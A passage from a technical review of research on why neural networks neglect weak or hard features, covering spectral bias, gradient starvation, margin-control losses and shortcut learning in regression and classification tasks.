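Stopping too soon is another confound, because a plateau like those of deep linear networks can look like the end of training. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that errors in the rapidly varying part of a target can remain after the loss has effectively levelled off. Tracking the recovered share and training until it stops rising is safer.

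Normalisation can remove the difference in feature strength that the test relies on. If every feature has its own input, a network might appear to use weak features well only because the training pipeline had already standardised them. Mixing the features prevents this. If one input is the sum of the strong and weak features and another is their difference, both inputs have the same variance, so standardising them preserves the 10 to 1 ratio between the features.

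Finally, a network may be too small to represent both features. One can first remove the strong feature from the input and the target and train the same network on what remains. If the network learns the weak feature, it can represent that feature at that amplitude. Training wider networks on the original task then shows whether the original network was too small for both. A further control is to raise the weak feature's amplitude to match the strong one's. If the network still misses the weak feature, that feature must be hard to learn for some reason other than its low amplitude.

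### Frequency against amplitude

One such reason is that the target may change rapidly as the feature changes. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with a single input z between 0 and 1 and a target made of ten sine waves:

$$y = \sum_i A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z + \varphi_i), \qquad k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50.$$

"On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer to fit a sum of ten sine waves, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. During training, the paper tracked what fraction of each wave's amplitude the network had reproduced. When all ten waves had amplitude 1, the network fitted the slow ones first. It still did so when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest accounted for 100 times as much of the target's variance as the slowest.

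Rahaman and colleagues suggest that this happens because rapidly varying functions need large weights, which take time to grow. They also randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, which degraded the fast waves most. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same preference for slow waves across common optimisers, architectures and losses, and even with quasi-Newton methods, which use information about the curvature of the loss. The strength of the preference depends on the activation function.

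The amplitudes in this experiment belong to the target, so they are coefficients in the terms used here. The result shows that frequency can outweigh a tenfold difference in coefficients, but it does not directly test a feature with low amplitude in the input. However, input amplitude affects the target's frequency. If the network receives $x = az$ instead of $z$, then $\sin(2\pi kz)$ becomes $\sin(2\pi (k/a)x)$. Reducing the input's amplitude tenfold makes the target vary ten times as fast per unit of input, so a low-amplitude feature can also be a high-frequency one for the network.

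*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a similar but broader account. It analyses very deep networks in a regime where the neural tangent kernel's eigenvectors line up with the main directions of variation in the training inputs. Training then favours those directions, so the network learns low frequencies first only when the inputs emphasise them. Changing how the inputs encode a number can make the network favour other frequencies.

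In a small demonstration, amplitude had more influence than Rahaman and colleagues found. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection*, trained a two-layer network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on sums of waves at 1, 5 and 10 Hz. When the 1 Hz wave was the largest and the 10 Hz wave the smallest, the relative errors were 0.02 for the 1 Hz wave and 0.21 for the 10 Hz wave. When the order of amplitudes was reversed, the errors were 0.44 and 0.28, and the network fitted the 10 Hz wave best of the three. When the 5 Hz wave was the largest and the 1 Hz wave the smallest, the network still fitted the 10 Hz wave worst, with an error of 0.38. Both amplitude and frequency therefore seem to affect how well the network fits a wave.

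In a very wide network with a fixed kernel, the size of a component in the target should not affect its relative error, because every component's error shrinks by a factor that depends only on its eigenvalue. This agrees with the sine-wave results of Rahaman and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their network's kernel changed during training, or because leftover error from the largest wave spilled into the others. We cannot tell which from one small network stopped at one point in training. To address the problem, Zhou and colleagues normalised each frequency across samples before training.

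In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) ran a larger study of output amplitude in scientific computing. They trained networks to predict the later state of a physical system from its initial state, and split the solutions into patterns called modes. Each mode k has a singular value $\sigma_k$, which measures its size across the training solutions, and an error $L_k$, which on the training data is 1 if the network has learned nothing about the mode. The total error weights each $L_k$ by $\sigma_k^2$. A mode whose singular value is a hundredth of the largest therefore has one ten-thousandth of the largest mode's weight, so ignoring it barely increases the total error.

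For two equations that describe waves and shocks in fluids, the networks learned the large, slowly varying modes best and neglected the small ones. Most of the total error still came from large and intermediate modes because they count for more, so an overall error score would be a poor measure of how well the networks learned the small modes. The optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each network parameter, reduced the imbalance between modes. Modes also interfered with one another during training, but less in wider networks, which is a reason to include network size among the controls.

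### Designs that vary a feature's strength

Few regression studies vary how strongly a predictive feature appears in the input. Bombari and Mondelli come closest to the test described above, but they vary the spurious feature instead of the core one. Their target depends only on the core feature, and the spurious feature is correlated with it. In ordinary linear regression with enough examples to determine every coefficient, average reliance on the spurious feature is zero. A ridge penalty makes it positive because the penalised model spreads weight across correlated inputs. Reliance then grows with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's covariance matrix, which is the feature's variance in the direction where it varies most.

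One experiment used photographs of boats and trucks with partly whitened backgrounds. More whitening made the network rely less on the background but increased its error on ordinary test images. The comparison controlled for the background's total variance, so it shows the effect of concentrating variance in a few directions, not of making the whole background brighter.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error falls in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rises with the penalty. The Bayes-optimal predictor ignores this feature, but a model trained on limited, noisy data can predict better on average by using it a little. A fair test should therefore also compare a network with the best method for the same number of examples, or it may count a sensible response to scarce data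 as neglect.

Unlike linear regression, two-layer networks relied on the spurious feature even without a penalty. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli studied a wide network with only its last layer trained, and proved that it acts like ridge regression with a hidden penalty whose size depends on the activation function. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. Setting weight decay to zero therefore doesn't necessarily remove the shrinkage.

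*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of a useful signal. Each synthetic example is a set of elements, one of which carries information about the target while the rest cluster together. The informative element differs from the others by one of four amounts. A network with standard attention, which predicts from a weighted average of the elements, made larger errors as this difference shrank. A modified attention layer cut the mean squared error by 20% at the smallest difference and 67% at the largest, so standard attention had failed to use some of the available information at every level.

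However, this does not isolate the effect of amplitude, because the target also contains a term proportional to the informative element's strength. Making the signal fainter therefore changes the task too. Part of the failure is also a limit on what the layer can represent, since a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of its elements.

Theoretical work has also focused on inputs with equal variance in every direction. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) study a target that depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, and note that unequal variances have received less attention. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) describes the effect of unequal variances on nonlinear regression as "less well understood" than in the linear case.

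*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) examines inputs with a single high-variance direction, including cases where useful features lie outside it. A step of feature learning, in which the network adapts its internal representation, can improve predictions if that direction is partly aligned with the target. If the direction is unrelated to the target, a well-tuned model without this step does at least as well.

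Synthetic tests of feature neglect are less common in regression than in classification, where designs such as Hermann and colleagues' two-feature task vary availability and predictivity separately. None of the regression studies above lowers a core feature's input amplitude while holding its predictivity and the target fixed, then compares a nonlinear network with the best predictor. The strongest evidence that low amplitude alone causes neglect in regression still comes from the mathematics of linear models and fixed kernels.

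### Shortcuts when the target is a number

Tests of shortcut learning in regression are also recent. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that existing work on spurious correlations deals only with classification. Their claim overlooks Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, but benchmarks with continuous targets were scarce.

Each image in the synthetic dataset ColoredRotatedMNIST shows a handwritten 2 rotated by between 0° and 180° on a red, blue, green or yellow background. The network has to predict the angle. Each colour has 450 training images in its own 45° range and 50 in each of the other three, so colour indicates the right range 75% of the time. In the test set, every colour appears equally often at every angle.

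A network with standard training was wrong by 12.9° on average, whereas a rule that ignored the digit and gave the median training angle for each colour would be wrong by about 56°. The network therefore used the digit's rotation heavily, but some of its predictions were far worse than the average. Among combinations of colour and angle with few training images, the mean error was 15.3° and the worst was 91.9°. Scarcity alone did not explain the errors, since the mean error was lower for combinations with no training images (13.5°) than for those with a moderate number (20.2°).

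It is hard to say how much of this is neglect. Handwriting slants, and a 2 turned upside down still looks rather like a 2, so the image does not always determine the angle. When it doesn't, the best predictor for the training data would also lean towards the usual range of angles for that colour, much as the best estimate from a noisy reading leans towards the average.

Xu and colleagues also built two matched tasks in which three background colours had the same relation to the targets. In one, the network identified a digit from 1 to 9, and in the other it predicted the angle of a rotated 2. In classification, errors were almost all-or-nothing once a digit fell outside its colour's usual group. In regression, they grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range. Neighbouring angles look alike, so training on one helps the network predict the next, whereas training on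 many 3s does little to help it recognise a 4. The two tasks also use different images, so the type of target may not fully explain the contrast.

Worst-group accuracy is hard to apply to regression because errors vary in size and a continuous target has no natural groups. The worst group's error depends on how finely one divides the target's range. An error curve for each value of the shortcut gives more information.

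Xu and colleagues propose two remedies, L-MDS and F-MDS, which give more weight to examples from rare combinations of target and shortcut. Both divide the target into bins and smooth the number of examples across neighbouring bins, so the count for a rare age, for instance, is partly based on the counts for similar ages. They also share counts between similar values of the shortcut. L-MDS measures similarity by the distribution of targets for each value, while F-MDS uses the network's average internal features for each value. In training, each example is weighted inversely to a power of its smoothed counts.

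The methods were tested on faces, outdoor webcam pictures, satellite images and computer programs. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over five training runs.

| Target | Possible shortcut | Standard training | L-MDS | F-MDS | Best existing method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | Ethnicity | 7.39 | 7.30 | 7.22 | 7.23 |
| Temperature (°C) | Camera | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.49 |
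| Poverty index | Country | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.492 |
| Program run time (ms) | Programming language | 268.7 | 243.4 | 250.5 | 248.2 |

The better of the two methods reduced the error by 2% to 9%. An existing method did better on temperature, and the advantage over the best alternative on age was only 0.01 years. Gains were larger where data were scarce. For program run times, F-MDS cut the error from 529.8 to 429.0 milliseconds in bins with fewer than 20 examples, but raised it from 165.4 to 196.0 milliseconds in bins with more than 100.

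Xu and colleagues also report larger gains on faces in two harder tests, one with some age ranges missing from training and another with only 10% of the training data. For standard training and both remedies, the overall error in one test matches that in the other to two decimal places, so these figures need checking.

Both methods require a label for the shortcut on every training example. Their success also does not show that standard training had neglected a core feature. A camera's location helps to predict temperature, and reweighting changes which examples count most, bringing the training data closer to the balanced test set. Reweighting could therefore improve test performance even if the original predictor was optimal for the original data.

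## How can one feature stop another from being learned?

In linear regression, a strong feature can remove error that a weak one could have reduced, and training ends once no error is left. Most classifiers instead train on cross-entropy, whose slope never reaches zero, so every predictive feature keeps receiving some training signal. However, that signal can become too small to matter.

### How a large margin removes the training signal

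For an example with margin $m = y f_\theta(x)$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\sigma(-m)\; y\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The term $y\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ contains all the weight changes that would raise the margin, including those that act through weak features. The factor σ(−m) scales all of them equally and depends only on the margin, so if one feature alone has produced a large margin, the signal for every other feature in that example shrinks too. Under squared loss the corresponding factor is 1 − m.

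| Margin | Factor under cross-entropy | Compared with the start | Factor under squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | −4 |

At a margin of 5, an example has about 1/75 of its initial influence. Squared loss removes the signal sooner, at a margin of 1, and reverses it at larger margins, because it also penalises scores that are too large.

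Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs that both indicate the label perfectly, with amplitudes of 1 and 0.1. If the weak input were trained alone by gradient flow on cross-entropy, its contribution to the margin would reach 1 at time 272. Beside the strong input, it contributes only 0.055 at that time, because the total margin is 5.6 and the weak input always supplies 1/101 of it. Its contribution keeps growing, but would reach 1 only when the total margin reached 101, at about time 7 × 10⁴³, far beyond the length of any real training run. Under squared loss, its contribution would stop growing at 0.0099.

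### Bright dogs and dark cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They considered a class in which every example contains feature A and a fraction λ also contain feature B. The features have the same amplitude, and neither occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one is enough to determine the label.

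Feature A gets a training signal from every example in the class, but feature B gets one only from some. The examples with B also contain A, so their margins grow as the network learns A, and the signal for B shrinks. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ of belonging to it. The margin from A alone is then $M = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the margin from B alone is at most λM, where λ is the fraction of the examples that contain B. If a tenth of the examples contain B and the required probability is 99.99%, M is 9.2 and B's margin is at most 0.92, so an input with only B gets a probability of at most 72%. If one example in a hundred contains B, the limit is 52%.

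The proof assumes that the two classes activate separate hidden units from the start. It also covers only features that the network can do without in training, since A is always present. The network therefore responds weakly to B because a redundant feature displaces it, which is not neglect in the strict sense.

The researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, then trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. It classified 100% of the altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the untouched ones. The researchers concluded that brightness had stopped the network from learning features such as whiskers and body shape. The result shows that the network relied heavily on brightness, but not why, because a network that learned shapes slowly, without any interference from brightness, could have failed in the same way.

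The paper also analyses the hinge loss, which keeps the signal at full strength up to a margin of 1 and then cuts it to zero. This makes training faster, but it doesn't help the network learn feature B any better, because B stops receiving a signal once the examples that contain it reach a margin of 1.

### A formal definition and a penalty on scores

Two years later, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theory. They treated a wide network as linear in its weights, as in the neural tangent kernel limit, and split its behaviour on the training set into independent directions, which they called features. Each feature j has a strength $s_j$. The trained network's response to it, $z_j^*$, is the sum of the examples' margins, each weighted by how much of the feature the example contains. Feature i starves feature j if

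$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening i lowers the final response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under cross-entropy with a small weight penalty when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across examples. The stronger one starves the weaker one.

Under squared loss with the same kind of penalty, by contrast, the response to feature j is $\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$ times a constant that depends on how the feature is spread across examples. The strength of feature i does not appear, so by this definition starvation cannot occur. But whether squared loss prevents one feature from displacing another depends partly on what counts as a feature. In the example with two perfect inputs, the inputs always vary together, so the theory treats them as one feature, and the strong input's near-total control of the output doesn't count as starvation.

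Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect in a nonlinear network by training a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups with a gap of 0.1. The network now used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

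Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the network's scores:

$$L = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i f_\theta(x_i)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_\theta(x_i)^2.$$

For a single example with margin m, the two terms balance where σ(−m) = λm. With λ = 0.1, this happens at a margin of about 1.6, and increasing the margin further raises the loss. In the linearised theory, the penalty removes the interaction between features however much they overlap. In the two-dimensional task, it restored the curved boundary.

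The penalty also raised accuracy on adversarially altered images from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (92.8% and 92.9%). On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version of the penalty used on CelebA had four settings to tune, two for each class.

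Colored MNIST is a less convincing test of the theory. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only greyscale digits. But the network got only 70.0% of the training examples right, whereas the best predictor for those data follows colour and gets about 85% right. Spectral decoupling moved the network away from that predictor, which helped because the relationship between colour and label reversed in the test set. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using the test environment, as they did for the competing methods.

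In a further test, with the digit removed and only the colour left, the penalised network was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the standard network. It had also learned the misleading colour rule, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) later uses "gradient starvation" in a different sense, to describe how directions related to syntax dominate the gradient in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Its analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic function. If the remaining errors are of similar size in all directions, a direction with a tenth of the curvature has a hundredth of the expected squared gradient. Shallow directions are therefore learned slowly, as low-amplitude features are in regression. Removing the steep directions would not speed up the shallow ones,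 so no feature is holding back another.

### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues offer a competing explanation. In their linear task, one input equals the label, but the classifier relied on a large shortcut and noise instead. The question is why training does not eventually settle on the perfect input, since the examples that contradict the shortcut keep small margins and therefore a strong training signal.

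If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves its weights towards the direction of the maximum-margin solution. That solution is the smallest set of weights, by sum of squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It may not be the solution that uses the most reliable feature.

Some approximate arithmetic shows how training can favor the shortcut over the perfect input. Suppose 10 of 10,000 examples contradict the shortcut, and each example has 5,000 noise inputs. Using only the perfect input requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the sum. This gives the 10 contradicting examples a margin of −1, which the noise inputs can raise by the required 2 because each example's noise is a long random pattern almost unrelated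 to the others. Weights that pick out these 10 patterns add about 4 × 10/5,000 = 0.008. Chance overlaps between patterns increase the sum somewhat, but the total is still a few hundredths, far below 1.

The general theorem of Puli and colleagues requires a large sample, fewer than a tenth of the examples contradicting the shortcut, many noise inputs for each contradicting example, and a large enough shortcut. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier then draws more of its score from the shortcut than from the perfect feature. On new examples that contradict the shortcut, it does no better than chance. The result holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so excess parameters do not explain it.

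But the argument depends on counterexamples being scarce. In the arithmetic above, memorising noise gets harder as more examples contradict the shortcut, and it would become harder than learning the perfect feature at around 1,250 counterexamples, or fewer if overlaps are counted. If the number of noise inputs and the share of counterexamples stayed fixed, enough data would therefore remove the shortcut's advantage.

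A classifier that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples that agree with it. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their task, if there are fewer inputs than examples and all training margins are equal, the classifier must use the perfect feature alone. They therefore propose four "margin control" losses, which stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough:

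- **σ-damp** multiplies the score by 1 − σ(m/T) before applying cross-entropy, where T is a chosen constant. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- **σ-stitch** is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin u. Beyond u, it treats a margin of m as 2u − m, so the loss rises again.
- **Marg-log** adds $\lambda\log(1+f_\theta(x)^2)$ to cross-entropy.
- **Spectral decoupling** adds $\lambda f_\theta(x)^2$, as before.

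The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. In each pair of figures, the researchers chose the settings for the first using validation data labelled by group, and for the second using only class labels. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

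| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

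All four losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset, and they also beat Just Train Twice when the groups are unlabelled. The improvement on CelebA is much smaller than the one Pezeshki and colleagues reported, mainly because the baseline is 72.8% instead of 40.4%. Puli and colleagues found that cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, much as margin control does. In their best cross-entropy run, the loss was about the same on examples that agreed with the shortcut as on examples that contradicted it.

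### When controlling the margin is not enough

Lim and colleagues object that shortcuts can survive even when margins cannot grow. They asked what happens to a linear network under spectral decoupling as the penalty becomes very strong. All scores are then close to zero, where cross-entropy is nearly a quadratic function:

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8} + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2.$$

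This is squared loss with a small target margin of 1/(2λ + 0.5) instead of 1. The decision boundary therefore approaches that of a network trained with squared loss. Adding the penalty to squared loss does not move the boundary.

For Lim and colleagues' clustered data, the squared-loss boundary still favours the shortcut, because the shortcut's clusters hold most of the examples and their directions have the largest kernel eigenvalues. In a test with a small nonlinear network and four clusters of points, enlarging the shortcut's clusters tilted the boundary when the clusters were wide but had no effect when they were very tight. With a penalty strength of 1, the cross-entropy boundary was close to the squared-loss boundary, as predicted.

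This result is compatible with Puli and colleagues' because the two tasks differ. In Puli and colleagues' task, one input equals the label exactly. Squared loss can reach zero there only if every example has a margin of 1, and they prove that such a classifier uses the perfect feature alone, so a very strong margin penalty would lead to the right answer. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, the inputs are noisy and no linear function gives every example the same margin. The best linear predictor under squared loss for those data favours common clusters. Margin control can therefore correct a preference that comes from how training chooses among perfect fits, but not one that already exists in the best available fit.

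Real images probably fall between these two cases. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, but a network can identify the bird only imperfectly from pixels. A network trained with the best margin-control loss still misclassified about a fifth of the images in the worst-performing group.

### A linear shortcut and a nonlinear target

Both of these analyses concern features that a linear model can use. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a core feature that requires a nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is positive when the first two numbers differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining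 numbers are noise.

They trained a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, on cross-entropy. Every step used fresh examples. The network therefore could not lower its loss by memorising the noise of particular examples, as the classifier of Puli and colleagues did. Training went through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that all units push the prediction in the shortcut's direction.
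2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's predictions simply follow the shortcut.
3. For the rest of training, examples that agree with the shortcut (the majority) have large positive margins, and those that contradict it (the minority) have large negative ones. The majority's signal shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, but the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

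LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after a number of steps proportional to log(d), up to a slowly varying factor, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d increases. Without the shortcut, the same network would learn XOR in about as many steps. This is neglect in the strict sense because the network follows the shortcut even though only XOR determines the label completely.

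The theorem requires the minority's share to shrink as the inputs get longer, faster than 1/log(d). The reason lies in the balance between the two groups. The majority pushes the shortcut weights up and the minority pushes them down. If the typical margin is γ for the majority and −γ for the minority, the pushes cancel when

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\gamma) = \lambda\,\sigma(\gamma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

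If λ is constant, the shortcut weights stop growing at the balance point. But both groups still increase the XOR weights, since XOR is correct for both. If λ shrinks quickly enough, the balance point moves too far for the shortcut weights to reach it within the training time the theorem covers.

The evidence for a constant λ is preliminary. In an idealised model with one hidden unit, the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$ once the shortcut weight has levelled off. If 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the examples contradict the shortcut, an XOR weight starting from 0.01 would overtake the shortcut weight after about 13, 59 or 404 time units, respectively. The model therefore still learns the XOR feature, but with a delay that grows almost in inverse proportion to the fraction of counterexamples.

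In simulations with 100 inputs, a network with 50 hidden units eventually classified both groups correctly when λ was large enough. In a smaller network with ten hidden units, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. Some specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut. The shortcut units remained, which is relevant to methods that retrain only a network's last layer.

### Smaller batches

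Because the majority's influence on the average gradient matters so much, how the gradient is sampled during training might matter too. Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which the colour matched the label 90% of the time. They added mild noise to the images and compared gradient descent on the whole training set with gradient descent on batches of 128 examples.

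Both networks classified all the training images correctly. At the end of training with full batches, examples of the same colour still had similar effects on the network's weights. With small batches, the examples with similar effects were those of the same digit class. Test accuracy on familiar data was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. The researchers measured shortcut bias on pairs of examples where colour and digit give conflicting evidence about whether the labels match. Smaller batches reduced this bias across a range of batch sizes, while adding more noise to the images increased it.

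To explain this, Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game. Each example is a player that can train either a core part of the network or a shortcut part, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Payoffs are highest when all examples train the core part. But an example that trains the core part while most others train the shortcut part gets a low payoff, so the shortcut is the safer choice. In this model, every example ends up training the shortcut part when payoffs depend on the whole dataset. With small random batches, examples that train the core part are sometimes grouped together, which raises their payoffs and lets their strategy spread.

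The mathematics assumes squared loss and a network already divided into separate core and shortcut parts. It also applies the random grouping to a weighted count of examples rather than to actual batches. The experiment is more informative than the model, but it is small. Smaller batches also mean more weight updates per pass through the data, and this alone could give the network time to learn a slower feature. The effect may not carry over to other optimisers. Jacobs and Burkholz found that small batches can make the optimiser Muon return to learning strong components first, which would favour a shortcut if it were the stronger feature.

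### Where the explanations conflict

| Account | Loss | Why the second feature loses | Would longer training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Cross-entropy | The stronger feature already makes the margins large | No, in their two-dimensional task |
| Puli and colleagues | Cross-entropy | The shortcut plus memorised noise needs smaller weights | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Squared, or cross-entropy with a strong score penalty | Common clusters dominate the best linear fit | No |
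| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Cross-entropy | The network learns the shortcut first, which shrinks the signal | Probably, if the share of counterexamples is constant |
| Li and colleagues | Squared | The full-batch gradient favours the shortcut's part of the network | Not with full batches |

Researchers disagree most sharply over why spectral decoupling works. Pezeshki and colleagues derived it to stop features from interacting. Puli and colleagues point out that it also solves their linear task, which violates an assumption of that theory. They attribute its success to the equal margins it encourages, which also explains why their three other losses help. Their account is better supported for tasks with a perfect core feature, but it explains little about the two-dimensional example, where either boundary classifies every point correctly and no shortcut misleads the network.

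The accounts also differ on what would fix the problem. If a network has memorised the noise in a few counterexamples, collecting more of them should help. If it merely learned the shortcut first, longer training should help. Neither remedy would change the preference that Lim and colleagues describe if the proportions of the clusters stayed the same, because that preference is a property of the best linear fit. A single low worst-group accuracy is compatible with all three causes, but an experiment that varied the number of examples, their proportions and the training time separately could tell them apart.

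## When does an easy feature beat a more reliable one?

The explanations above all predict that a network will sometimes use an easy feature instead of a more reliable one, but the tasks they are based on seldom vary ease and reliability separately. Hermann and colleagues built a classification task in which two hidden features each carry information about the label, and the experimenter can independently set how predictive and how available each feature is.

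### Two hidden features

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Within a class, both numbers are Gaussian with variance 1. Their means are $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, and they have a correlation $\sigma_{sc}$. The sign of $z_i$ matches the label with probability

$$\rho_i = \tfrac12\Big(1+\mathrm{erf}\big(\mu_i/\sqrt2\big)\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu_i = \sqrt2\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i-1),$$

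where erf is the error function of the normal distribution. Choosing the class mean therefore fixes the predictivity. A mean of 1.28 gives 0.90, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network sees only a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

in which $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplitudes. The inputs contain no other noise, so changing an amplitude leaves the feature's predictivity exactly as it was. Availability can also be varied by nesting, in which a feature passes through several layers of a random tanh network before it reaches the input. The trained network then has to undo those layers.

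To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues apply the trained classifier to 900 points on an even grid of $z_s$ and $z_c$ values. With each decision $\hat y$ coded as 0 or 1,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

A classifier's reliance score is 1 if it follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's. The paper also gives the range of the bias as −1 to 1, but the difference between two reliance scores can exceed 1. Li and colleagues later proposed a score that compares two features without subtracting an optimal classifier's score, so it can be positive when the data justify using the shortcut.

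The subtraction makes a large difference in this task. Hermann and colleagues set the core feature's predictivity to 0.9 and the correlation to 0.6. With these values, the standard formula for separating two Gaussian classes gives the following optimal classifiers.

| Shortcut's predictivity | Shortcut's class mean | Best weight on shortcut, relative to core | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
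| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 92.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 90.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 90.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | −0.25 | 90.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.46 | 92.4% |

When the shortcut's predictivity is below about 0.78, its best weight is negative. The shortcut and the core feature share some of their noise, so subtracting part of the shortcut removes some of that noise from the core feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.60 helps as much in this way as one with a predictivity of 0.90 helps as a direct clue. The best weight for a feature therefore depends on more than its predictivity.

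### Amplitude, depth and activation

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the default network favoured the one with the larger amplitude. When the ratio of shortcut to core amplitude, $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$, was high enough, the network could favour the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. The pattern was similar at correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. The network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples for 100 epochs with squared loss. Each reported bias is an average over ten runs.

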